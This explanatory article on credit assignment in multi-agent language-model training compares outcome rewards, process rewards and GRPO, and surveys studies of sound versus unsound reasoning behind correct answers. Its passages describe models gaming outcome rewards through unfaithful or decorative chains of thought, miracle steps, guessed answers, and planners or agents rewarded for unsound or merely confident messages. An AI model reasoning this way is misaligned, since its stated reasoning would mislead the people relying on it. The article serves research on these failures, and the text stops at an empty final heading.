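# Credit assignment in multi-agent language model reasoning: telling sound reasoning from plausible justification

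## How teams of language models are trained, and what credit assignment means

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to a single result. This old problem in machine learning has come up again because developers now train several language models to work together. The team produces one final answer, and a program marks it right or wrong. Training then has to use that one mark to adjust every model that took part, including any whose argument was bad or that the team didn't need.

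In this field an agent is a language model with a role, such as planner, solver or critic. Several agents may run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. A message is the text an agent passes on in one turn. In a pipeline, agents pass messages along until one gives the final answer. Some current systems are looser than a pipeline. In experiments that DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a lead agent creates named teammates when it needs them, gives each a task and exchanges messages with them through a mailbox.

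### A planner and a solver

An example with two agents, a planner and a solver, shows the difficulty. They must find how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The planner writes one message that proposes an approach and explains why it works, but does not give the answer. Suppose it proposes multiplying together the share of numbers not divisible by 2 and the share not divisible by 5, and says this is valid because 2 and 5 have no common factor and 100 is a multiple of 10. The solver reads this, calculates 1/2 × 4/5 × 100, and correctly answers 40.

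Suppose the planner proposes the same multiplication but gives a different reason, that shares like these can always be multiplied. This reason is plausible but false. For the numbers from 1 to 12, with 4 and 6 as the divisors, multiplication gives 7.5, while the true count is 8. For 2 and 5 up to 100, however, the false rule still gives the correct count, 40.

The planner's message has two parts. The choice to multiply the shares is a strategic decision: a choice of what to do, such as an approach, a subgoal or a delegation. The argument for why the shares may be multiplied is a tactical rationale, meaning the argument an agent gives for a particular step in carrying out a decision. The decision is the same in both versions, and it is a good one. The first rationale is sound reasoning, because its steps are correct and support the conclusion. The second is a plausible justification: it reads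 like sound reasoning but contains an error. (Text that played no part in producing the answer also counts as plausible justification, however correct it is.)

### Reward from a checked answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the text of the better attempts more probable. A rollout is one complete run of the pipeline on one problem. At the end, an answer checker compares the final answer with a known reference and gives a score, for example 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) contrast it with a process reward, which scores the individual steps.

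A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy problem every attempt may earn it. Training therefore uses an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than some baseline. An older method, PPO, obtains the baseline from a second model, usually about as large as the first, that learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the second model. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and compares them with one another:

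advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used groups of 64, and *PrAg-PO* (2026) starts from the same formula. The update raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast: a limit beyond which shifting a token's probability further brings no gain, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With an outcome reward, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage.

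Here are four rollouts of the planner and solver, assuming training applies the formula to the whole run. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Rollout | Planner's message | Solver's work | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiply the shares, for the sound reason | Follows the plan | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Multiply the shares, for the false reason | Follows the plan | 40 | 1 | +1 |
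| C | Multiply the shares, for the sound reason | Takes four fifths of 50 to be 45 | 45 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Subtract the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 | Follows the plan | 30 | 0 | −1 |

(Plan D subtracts the ten multiples of 10 twice.) The planner's message is equally good in A and C, yet one update makes it more likely and the other less likely. This noise averages out over many rollouts. But averaging doesn't separate the false reason in B from the true one in A, because both get the same reward as long as the answers agree.

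Process rewards are one possible remedy, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses them. A separate model scores each step, the method normalizes those scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. Tokens in different steps can therefore receive different values. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to get the step scores. People can mark each step by hand, which takes a lot of labor, or a procedure can sample many continuations from each step and estimate its value from them, which takes a lot of compute.

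Summing the step scores can also teach a model to think without ever solving anything. In one nine-step response from Cheng and colleagues' training runs, three steps of preliminary thinking scored well and several of the six solution steps were wrong. Summing the scores made the thinking more likely and the attempted solution less likely. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so that high scores could no longer make up for a bad step. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, process rewards needed only about 30% as many training steps to match training on checked answers, although the best model built on their main base model still got a tenth of its training signal from checked answers. A process reward therefore gives finer credit, but its value depends on the scorer and on how the method combines the scores.

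### One reward for a whole team

The easiest way to train a team is to give every member the same reward. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) does this in a pipeline close to the running example, in which one agent plans the search queries, a second selects evidence and a third writes the answer. The reward rises with the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, and falls when a fixed critic model estimates that the answer is fabricated. All three agents receive this reward, and each uses it to update only its own small set of extra weights.

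*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) has a solver, an inspector and a second solver that continues after the inspection. It trains every decision of all three with one score that combines accuracy, validity and correction. *MRC-MMAgent* argues against crediting only selected roles, because selecting roles after the fact changes what training optimizes. This is a fair mathematical point, but it does not make the shared score more informative about what each role contributed.

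In November 2026, a larger test, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), trained an organization made up of a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. Every token in the organization received the same collective advantage, with no estimate of any agent's contribution. The researchers dropped any group of rollouts whose rewards were all equal, since it offered nothing to compare. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, which suggests that a team can learn from a shared reward. However, benchmark scores measure only what the team delivers, and a team can deliver good work from a few good messages among many useless ones.

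Other developers have been less willing to rely on a flat reward. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and froze the subagents because they found credit assignment ambiguous and training unstable. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) keeps correctness of the final answer as the only team reward but uses rubrics to adjust how much of the resulting credit each subagent receives.

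### Minsky's problem and its two directions

This question long predates language models. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, which depends on a vast number of internal decisions. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) asked: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" One could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only when the decisions were largely independent of one another, and that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

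The paper uses a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs as a cautionary example. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to appear again in the same place. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed this on rewarding single instructions, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. Giving every token the same advantage is close to what Friedberg did. It probably works better now because a language model already writes mostly sensible text before this training begins, whereas Friedberg's program started with random instructions.

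Assigning credit in a team involves determining both which step in the run mattered (credit over time) and which agent took it (credit across agents). In rollout C, the solver makes an arithmetic error late in the run. In rollout D, the planner chooses a bad method at the start, and the solver follows the plan faithfully.

Credit assignment in both directions gets harder as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a single reasoned answer at roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens, and multi-turn runs with tool use at 100,000 to 500,000 or more. Under a flat reward, one wrong tool call on the third turn can lead to dozens of correct later actions receiving the same penalty. An earlier survey by the same researcher, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), describes a similar problem across agents. A critic's single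 objection may turn a 1,500-step run from failure to success, but it receives the same reward as routine messages.

Getting better at dividing credit between agents does not make a method better at judging each agent's reasoning, or vice versa. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on language models that play strategic games against each other, argues that dividing a reward between agents is "far from enough" to guide any one agent's reasoning. In the running example, a method could correctly give the planner half the credit for rollout B and still reward the false rule.

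### Which units can receive credit

Zhang's earlier survey, from May 2026, lists eight units to which a reward or credit signal can attach. From coarse to fine they are the team, the orchestrator, the role, the agent, the turn, the message, the tool call and the token. A role can differ from an agent, because five agents may all be searchers. The survey tags each of its 84 entries with the finest unit that it addresses above the token:

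| Finest unit | Entries |
|---|---|
| Agent | 23 |
| Role | 10 |
| Orchestrator | 8 |
| Turn | 5 |
| Message | 2 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

The message row has only two entries, which is surprisingly few given that such a team reasons through messages. One uses the outcomes of debates as a reward, and only the other, a method called C3, estimates what would have happened without a given message.

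The later survey covers work up to July 31, 2026, and counts 56 core methods, which directly change how credit from an outcome reaches different actions. Of these, 21 concern a single model's reasoning, 31 concern agents that act over many turns or mix the two settings, and 4 concern several agents. Among these four, M-GRPO compares results across different team compositions, SHARP samples subsets of the team to estimate what each agent adds, MAPPA has an AI evaluator score every action, and Dr. MAS computes each agent's advantage from that agent's own reward statistics. Zhang classifies C3 as a method that spans settings, so the exact count depends on how such methods are classified. Both surveys are one researcher's selection and don't cover the whole field, but reclassifying a few papers would still leave multi-agent methods a small minority.

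Even if each message received its own credit, the planner's decision to multiply and its reason for doing so would share one score, because both are in the same message. Credit for individual tokens could in principle separate them, but only once someone finds a way to tell which tokens state the decision and which argue for it.

### What "genuine reasoning" runs together

People who want training to reward genuine reasoning usually want the steps to be correct and the answer to depend on them. In a team, they also want the steps to be helpful. Reasoning can have some of these properties without the others, as small changes to the running example show.

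Correct steps may have no effect on the answer. Suppose the planner gives the sound reason for the multiplication, but the solver doesn't use it. Instead, the solver works from the fact that the number must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, counts four such numbers in every ten, and answers 40. Every line of the planner's message is true, but the answer would have been the same without it. A single model can also produce unused steps by writing out a derivation for an answer it had already reached. An experimenter can test for this by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

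A correct answer may also depend on a false step. In rollout B, for example, the solver might multiply the shares only because the planner's message stated that this is always allowed. Without that false rule, the solver would have tried something else.

A correct step may also do harm when the solver uses it. Suppose the planner tells the solver to write out all hundred numbers and strike out the multiples of 2 and 5. The method is correct, but the solver reaches its length limit around 70 and guesses wrongly. Without the message, it would have looked at the last digits and given the correct answer, 40. The marginal contribution of a message is the team's result with the message minus its result without it, which here is 0 − 1 = −1. If the cautious solver in B would have failed on its own, the false rule has a marginal contribution of +1.

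In a July survey, Zhang warns against combining such quantities into one unspecified number called credit, and lists plausibility and causal contribution among those to keep separate. Contribution alone is already several quantities, because "without the message" may mean with an empty message, a default one or another plan from the same planner, and each comparison can give a different figure. The choice of signal therefore determines what a team learns to produce. An outcome reward reinforces correct answers, and a removal test reinforces influence on the answer. A model that reads and scores the messages reinforces whatever it rates highly, so it rewards soundness only to the extent that it detects errors. With the cautious solver, the false rule in rollout B would get full credit from the outcome reward and the removal test, and also from a scoring model that missed the error.

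## Theory: what a final reward can and cannot distinguish

An outcome reward can favor sound messages over unsound ones only if sound messages lead to correct answers more often. This follows from a short calculation, which also resolves most of the apparent conflict between a theorem that outcome rewards favor correct reasoning and a theorem that they amplify errors.

### A worked example

Suppose the planner and solver face a harder problem than the one about 2 and 5. Half of the planner's plans are sound and half contain an error. The solver finds the correct answer after 80% of the sound plans and 60% of the unsound ones. An unsound plan can succeed because its error does not affect the answer or because the solver corrects it. Rewards are again 1 or 0, and the group of rollouts is large enough for its averages to match these rates.

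The mean reward is then 0.7. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), which here is 0.458. GRPO therefore gives every success an advantage of (1 − 0.7) / 0.458 = +0.655 and every failure one of (0 − 0.7) / 0.458 = −1.528.

| Plan | Answer | Share of rollouts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 40% | +0.655 |
| Unsound | Correct | 30% | +0.655 |
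| Sound | Wrong | 10% | −1.528 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 20% | −1.528 |

Training reinforces an unsound plan that succeeds exactly as strongly as a sound plan that succeeds, and 43% of the successful rollouts contain an unsound plan. The two kinds of plan differ only in how often they fail:

average advantage of sound plans = 0.8 × 0.655 − 0.2 × 1.528 = +0.218

average advantage of unsound plans = 0.6 × 0.655 − 0.4 × 1.528 = −0.218

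Over many rollouts, then, sound plans become more common, but any single comparison is much less reliable. If training drew one rollout of each kind, the sound plan would earn the higher reward 32% of the time and the unsound plan 12% of the time. They would earn the same reward in the remaining 56%.

To put this generally, let p be the share of sound plans, α the success rate after a sound plan, β the success rate after an unsound one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group:

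average advantage of sound plans = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

average advantage of unsound plans = −p(α − β) / σ

Neither formula refers to the argument in the plan. The direction of training depends entirely on the sign of α − β.

Now suppose the solver ignores the plan and solves 70% of the problems by its own method. Both success rates are then 70%, so their difference is zero and both averages are zero. Training does not push the planner toward good arguments or bad ones. The same holds for a single model that writes a derivation for an answer it has already guessed or recalled, a pattern that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls spurious reasoning.

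The difference can also be negative. Sound plans might succeed only 60% of the time because they are long and the solver runs out of space, while quick but unsound plans succeed 80% of the time. The averages then swap, to −0.218 for sound plans and +0.218 for unsound ones, and training raises the team's score by teaching the planner to write unsound plans.

### The theorem that outcome rewards favor correct reasoning

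Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only the final answer can favor correct reasoning. They consider one model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before its answer. A chain counts as correct if it expresses the necessary and accurate logic that leads to the true answer. They prove that under GRPO with an outcome reward, the expected advantage is positive for correct chains and negative for incorrect ones, so the model becomes steadily more likely to write a correct chain.

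The theorem needs a large group of rollouts with at least some variation in reward. It also assumes that correct chains lead to correct answers more often than incorrect chains do (α > β), which Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior. The proof is the calculation above. It is correct, but the result follows almost immediately from the assumption, because a reward for success favors whichever kind of reasoning succeeds more often.

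For a single model on a hard mathematics problem, the assumption is plausible. The same model writes the answer with the chain in its context, and few wrong derivations end in the right number. Wen and colleagues expect the gap to widen during training, as correct chains become more reliable and wrong chains reach the right answer less often. In the ideal case, with α near 1 and β near 0, the average advantage of a correct chain is √((1 − p)/p). If one chain in ten is correct, the advantage is +3, much larger than the +0.218 in the example.

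An earlier version of the paper, by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), described this kind of training as uniquely structured to encourage logical integrity. The published version drops that wording and discusses how the theorem can fail. A base model may have biases or false beliefs from its original training, and if these appear in chains that end in correct answers, GRPO may reinforce them. The researchers suspect, reasonably, that this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, mixed languages and was hard to read.

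Training can also stop too early, because a group provides no learning signal when every rollout in it succeeds, no matter how many unsound reasoning chains remain. Wen and colleagues encountered this problem in their training.

A subtler difficulty is that β averages over all kinds of unsound plans. Suppose half of the unsound plans use a false rule that happens to suit these problems and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half make ordinary mistakes and succeed 30% of the time. The average for unsound plans is still 60%, so the assumption holds and sound plans still receive +0.218. But plans that use the false rule receive +0.436, twice as much as sound plans, and plans with ordinary mistakes receive −0.873.

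As training removes the ordinary mistakes, the success rate of the remaining unsound plans climbs from 60% toward 90%. Once it passes 80%, the assumption is false. If the share of each kind of plan grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its average advantage, the share of sound plans rises from 50% to about 56% and then declines permanently. Correct reasoning therefore keeps increasing only if the assumption holds after every update, not just at the start.

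Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, assume this requirement in their theorem. They treat reasoning as a sequence of steps. At each step the model chooses among fixed operations, and only the final output earns a reward. They prove that training finds the correct sequence if the correct operation at every step has an advantage of at least some fixed margin, both for the initial model and for every model at least as likely as the initial one to choose correctly at each step. The number of updates needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

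An advantage can be too small to use. One example is a parity problem, in which the model must learn which of a string of bits to multiply together. A correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, the advantage is 1/524,288.

### What changes in a pipeline

In a pipeline, the planner writes the reasoning and another agent writes the answer. α and β then depend on what the later agents do with the plan, so the planner's training can go wrong even if its knowledge of logic is excellent. The table below starts from the worked example and changes only what happens after the plan, assuming that a solver without the plan succeeds 70% of the time. Unsound plans receive the opposite of the value in the last column.

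| What happens after the plan | Success after a sound plan | Success after an unsound plan | Average advantage of sound plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver always uses the plan | 80% | 60% | +0.218 |
| The solver ignores half of the plans | 75% | 65% | +0.109 |
| A verifier agent repairs half of all failures | 90% | 80% | +0.140 |
| A verifier agent repairs 25% of failures after sound plans and 75% after unsound ones | 85% | 90% | −0.076 |

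The last row is plausible. Sound plans usually fail because the solver slips, for example by making an arithmetic error in the middle of a long calculation, while unsound plans often fail because the plan itself contains a false claim. A verifier agent that is good at spotting false claims but poor at rechecking arithmetic will therefore rescue mostly unsound plans, so the team improves while the planner learns to reason worse.

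Even a verifier that repairs all errors equally well slows the planner's learning, and the better the repairs, the greater the slowdown. Barzilai and colleagues analyze a case in which a run has a chance λ of recovering from each wrong step. They show that the correct step's margin is at least (1 − λ)/λ and that, with this margin, their bound on the number of training updates is proportional to 1/(1 − λ). The bound is five times as high for a recovery chance of 90% as for 50%, and fifty times as high for 99%.

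A weak solver can cause the opposite problem, because a good plan is worth little to a solver that can't carry it out. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for a tiny task. The model sees a 1 or a 2 with equal probability and must write two more digits. Two 1s are always accepted as correct, but two 2s are accepted only if the model saw a 1, so writing 2s is right half of the time.

Suppose the model initially writes 1 with a probability of 20% at each step. If the first digit is a 1, the run succeeds only when the next one is also a 1, which is 20% of the time. If the first digit is a 2, the run succeeds when the next one is a 2 (80%) and the model saw a 1 (50%), which is 40% of the time. Training therefore reinforces the 2s, and success settles at one half. This happens whenever the starting probability is below one third; above that, the model learns the right answer. If a planner writes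 the first digit and a solver the second, training moves the planner away from the correct plan because the solver can't yet use it.

Joint training can raise β, whereas Wen and colleagues, whose theorem considers only a single model, expect it to fall. The solver also receives the outcome reward when the plan is unsound, and in those rollouts it gets more reward by ignoring or repairing the plan. A solver that learns to do this well raises β. The Logic Prior may therefore hold at the start of training and weaken because the solver is improving. The size of this effect in practice is an empirical question.

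### Does success amplify errors?

*AgenticRAG-R1* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a model that searches for documents and manages a memory of its earlier steps, gives the pessimistic theorem. In a run of T steps with a final reward r and no rewards for individual steps, each step implicitly receives r/T. If r is positive, the update raises the probability of an erroneous step even when that step's true contribution is negative, because it moves the weights in the direction that favors the step, by an amount proportional to r/T.

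This is right for a single successful run, at least for small updates and ignoring the effect of the other steps on the same weights. Jiang and colleagues leave out GRPO's comparison with the group for simplicity, but restoring it neither protects the correct steps around an erroneous one nor penalizes the erroneous step itself. In the worked example, an unsound plan that succeeds receives +0.655 with the comparison included.

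If the highest possible reward is 1 and a run received 1, removing a step cannot raise the reward, so no step has a negative contribution when contribution is measured by removal. A step in such a run can have a negative contribution only if contribution is an average of some kind, either over many runs or, as with the Shapley value, over incomplete versions of the same run. Jiang and colleagues require all steps' contributions to add up to the final reward, which fits the Shapley value, but they don't specify how to calculate the contributions.

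If a negative contribution means that the step lowers the chance of success over many runs, the theorem doesn't hold in expectation. Jiang and colleagues extend their result to many updates by multiplying the error in one step's credit by the average size of the step's gradient and by the number of updates. They conclude that erroneous steps grow steadily. But this calculation assumes in effect that training repeats one lucky run, and because it uses only the size of the gradients, it ignores that updates in different directions can cancel.

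Barzilai and colleagues calculate the expected update exactly, and in a setting that ought to suit the pessimistic theorem. Their training uses only successful runs and never penalizes a failure. Even so, the expected change in a step's score (the number that determines its probability) has the sign of 1 − 1/ρ, where

ρ = success rate when the model takes the step / success rate when it doesn't

In the worked example, ρ is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for a sound plan and 0.75 for an unsound one. Training makes sound plans more likely and unsound plans less likely, although every update comes from a success. Sound plans are 50% of all plans but 57% of the successful ones, so a model that imitates its successes will write more of them. Since probabilities must add up to one, the plans that training reinforces less often become less likely.

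On average, outcome rewards therefore amplify only the errors that go with above-average success, such as the false rule with a 90% success rate. An error that later steps always repair has no effect on success, so on average the reward neither reinforces nor discourages it. With few rollouts, chance can also reinforce a harmful step for a while.

Jiang and colleagues propose letting the model delete a step it recognizes as wrong, so that nothing written later can depend on it. They prove that the expected update to a deleted step is zero. Stating the result in expectation is reasonable, and the first theorem would have been better stated that way too. But deletion helps only with errors the model notices, and errors in a plausible justification are by definition hard to notice.

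*HieraMAS* (2026) describes a version of this problem for teams. It trains a selector that decides which language model fills each role. If one role fails but the others compensate, a positive final reward reinforces the choice of model for the failed role. This example again considers only a success, so it is little evidence of what happens on average. The paper proposes mixing the final reward with a separate reward for each role. If the final reward is +1 and the role's own reward is −1, the role's reward must have a weight above one half for the mixture to be negative. This works only because something other than the final answer has already shown that the role failed.

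Luck matters most when successes are rare. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lone success in a group of 16 receives an advantage of √15, or 3.87, against 1 for a success in an evenly split group. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would average four correct answers, so a lone success may well be a guess. Wang and colleagues write the chance of success as the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning plus the chance of reaching it some other way. If a model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses among four options the other 90%, only 31% of its successes come from reasoning.

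The problem extends beyond multiple choice. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of a standard set of about 7,400 mathematics problems as having answers from a limited range. That figure somewhat overstates the danger because it includes problems whose answers are whole numbers from −100 to 100. A random guess on one of these is right only 0.5% of the time, though a model presumably guesses better than that.

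Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every success the same fixed advantage and scales the failures' advantages to balance the successes. For any one problem, this multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by a single factor, so it changes how much each problem counts, but a guess still receives as much credit as a derivation that reaches the same answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a half-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. The gain may well come from reweighting the problems, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model guesses less.

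### Better estimates of the same quantity

More precise credit for each agent would be enough if noise were the only problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows what this precision can and cannot do. It first proves that the distribution of rewards alone doesn't reveal who contributed. Suppose two agents each output 0 or 1 at random. In one system the reward equals the first agent's output, and in another it equals the second agent's. Both systems earn a reward half of the time, even though the first agent fully determines the reward in one system and has no effect on it in the other. Telling the systems apart requires recording the agents' outputs together with the rewards.

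Training does record both. Ben-Gal and Tong show that giving every agent the shared reward already moves each of them, on average, in the direction that improves the team's result. The cost is noise, because each agent's update includes the luck of all the others, and the noise grows with the size of the team. One can reduce it by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output, such as the reward the team would have received without that agent. They prove that every signal of this kind has the same expected update as the shared reward, so lower noise is the only thing it can offer. (The proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

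Some ways of dividing the reward do change the direction, and not necessarily for the better. Ben-Gal and Tong study systems where several agents each propose an answer, a router picks one, and only the agent that wrote it is rewarded. Suppose the router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time and both answers are correct. Removing the first agent would not lower the team's reward, but the rule gives that agent 0.8 on average. They prove that an agent trained this way maximizes its own expected reward from being picked. If the router tends to pick confident prose, the agent will learn to write confidently.

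The most direct measure of a message's contribution to a pipeline is its advantage in C3, the method for crediting individual messages. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines this advantage as the expected reward given the message minus the expected reward before the agent wrote it. C3 estimates it by running the rest of the pipeline several times from that point, both with the message and with alternatives to it. In the worked example, a sound plan has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 and an unsound plan has −0.1. These match the earlier averages before GRPO divides them by 0.458.

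Chen and colleagues also measure influence, which is how much the next agent's response depends on the message it receives. If influence is near zero, the next agent is ignoring the message, so the message deserves no credit, but if influence is high, credit depends on how often the message leads to success. With perfect estimates, the false rule that succeeds 90% of the time would have an advantage of +0.2, twice that of the sound plan.

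## Measurements of the reasoning behind correct answers

Whether outcome rewards favor sound reasoning depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer and on whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. Researchers have measured both, mostly in single models.

### How often a correct answer has sound reasoning behind it

The most direct method is to have mathematicians read the solutions. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models whose developers used reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students checked solutions to 146 competition problems, and a solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The models answered 117 problems correctly (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) were sound. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical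 Olympiad, they gave 13 correct answers but no sound solutions.

From these counts, β, the success rate after unsound reasoning, is roughly 67% (59 of 88 solutions). All 58 sound solutions reached the right answer. Sound reasoning therefore succeeded more often, as the theorem of Wen and colleagues assumes, but most of the unsound solutions would also have earned the full reward. The difference in success rate is probably smaller within any one problem, where GRPO makes its comparisons, because sound solutions are more common on easy problems.

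*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, gives a similar figure. Of the chains of thought with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model relied on memorized facts that happened to fit. In others it later corrected its mistake, which is much less worrying.

Weaker models seem more likely to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models, so the olympiad figures from 2025 probably overstate the problem in today's leading models.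 None of these figures compares a model before and after training, so they don't show how much of the flawed reasoning the reward caused.

### Correct answers without a derivation

Sometimes a model gives a correct answer that does not follow from its written reasoning. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the base model Qwen2.5-32B attempted a competition problem about a tetrahedron. It used a wrong volume formula, set up a determinant with several wrong entries and never evaluated it. It then gave 104 as its answer, which is correct.

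Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such jumps miracle steps. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on final answers alone, and four annotators then examined correct answers that had unsound solutions. Of the 131 flaws they counted, 21 were miracle steps. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out that x is zero.

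Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach the answers without reasoning by making it answer immediately and collecting its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws.

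Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorized many answers before this training began, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Some of their data look more like estimation than memorization. For example, the candidates for a problem whose answer is 809 also included 807, 808 and 810.

Stronger models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model's correct answers had all rested on unsound reasoning. On those questions, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases, and the reasoning of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was unsound in 12 of 25.

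The reward also affects the reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained the same base model again with a reward from a second model, which scored each solution against criteria written for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the new model wrote longer derivations. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and graded these results, which is a weakness, although the researchers' comparison with human verdicts showed no bias toward the new model.

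### Two measures of a chain of thought

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the same models before and after training on final answers. They measured whether each model used its chain of thought and whether an outside reader could work from it, rather than grading the steps.

Causal Importance of Reasoning measures use. Suppose a model writes a chain of T tokens and then an answer. The researchers cut the chain after the first k tokens, force the model to answer at that point, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer as before. They do this for every k and compare each p_k with p_T, the probability after the full chain. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The score is the average:

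causal importance = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1, …, T

In a ten-token chain on the problem about 2 and 5, the probability of answering 40 might be 10% after each of the first five tokens and 90% from then on. With base-2 logarithms, each of the first five cuts contributes 0.53 and the others nothing, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% from the first token onward, the score is zero, and the chain was probably an afterthought. A low score isn't conclusive, because a long chain that settles the answer in its opening lines also scores near zero, even if the model needed those lines.

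Sufficiency of Reasoning measures whether the chain is complete enough for a reader. The researchers delete every appearance of the answer from the chain and tell another model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the remaining reasoning exactly, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A chain that contains the calculation 1/2 × 4/5 × 100 leads to 40 either way and scores 1. A chain that contains only the instruction to multiply the two shares by the total scores 0, because GPT-4o mini needs the question to find the numbers.

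### What training on answers did to the two scores

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The models could already follow instructions but had no earlier training of this kind. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored problems including small sudokus, matrix rotations, ciphers and geometry. For each task, the researchers used 20,000 training examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

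In the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. The smaller Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose in the larger one. The Llama model was the most extreme case. By the end of training on a number puzzle called Futoshiki, its entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its instructions.

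If such chains don't contribute to the answer, a model should learn just as well without them. Yu and colleagues tested this by training separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one score had ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is convincing evidence that the scores reflect whether a model needs its chain, since a chain it needs should improve its results.

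Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. This threshold didn't hold on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy there rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, but causal importance still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because a model can't get much better at these problems without working through them, whereas it can learn to solve many of the puzzles using shortcuts.

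The pattern also appears outside text puzzles. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examined models that reason in words before they predict a path of movement. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

### Two remedies

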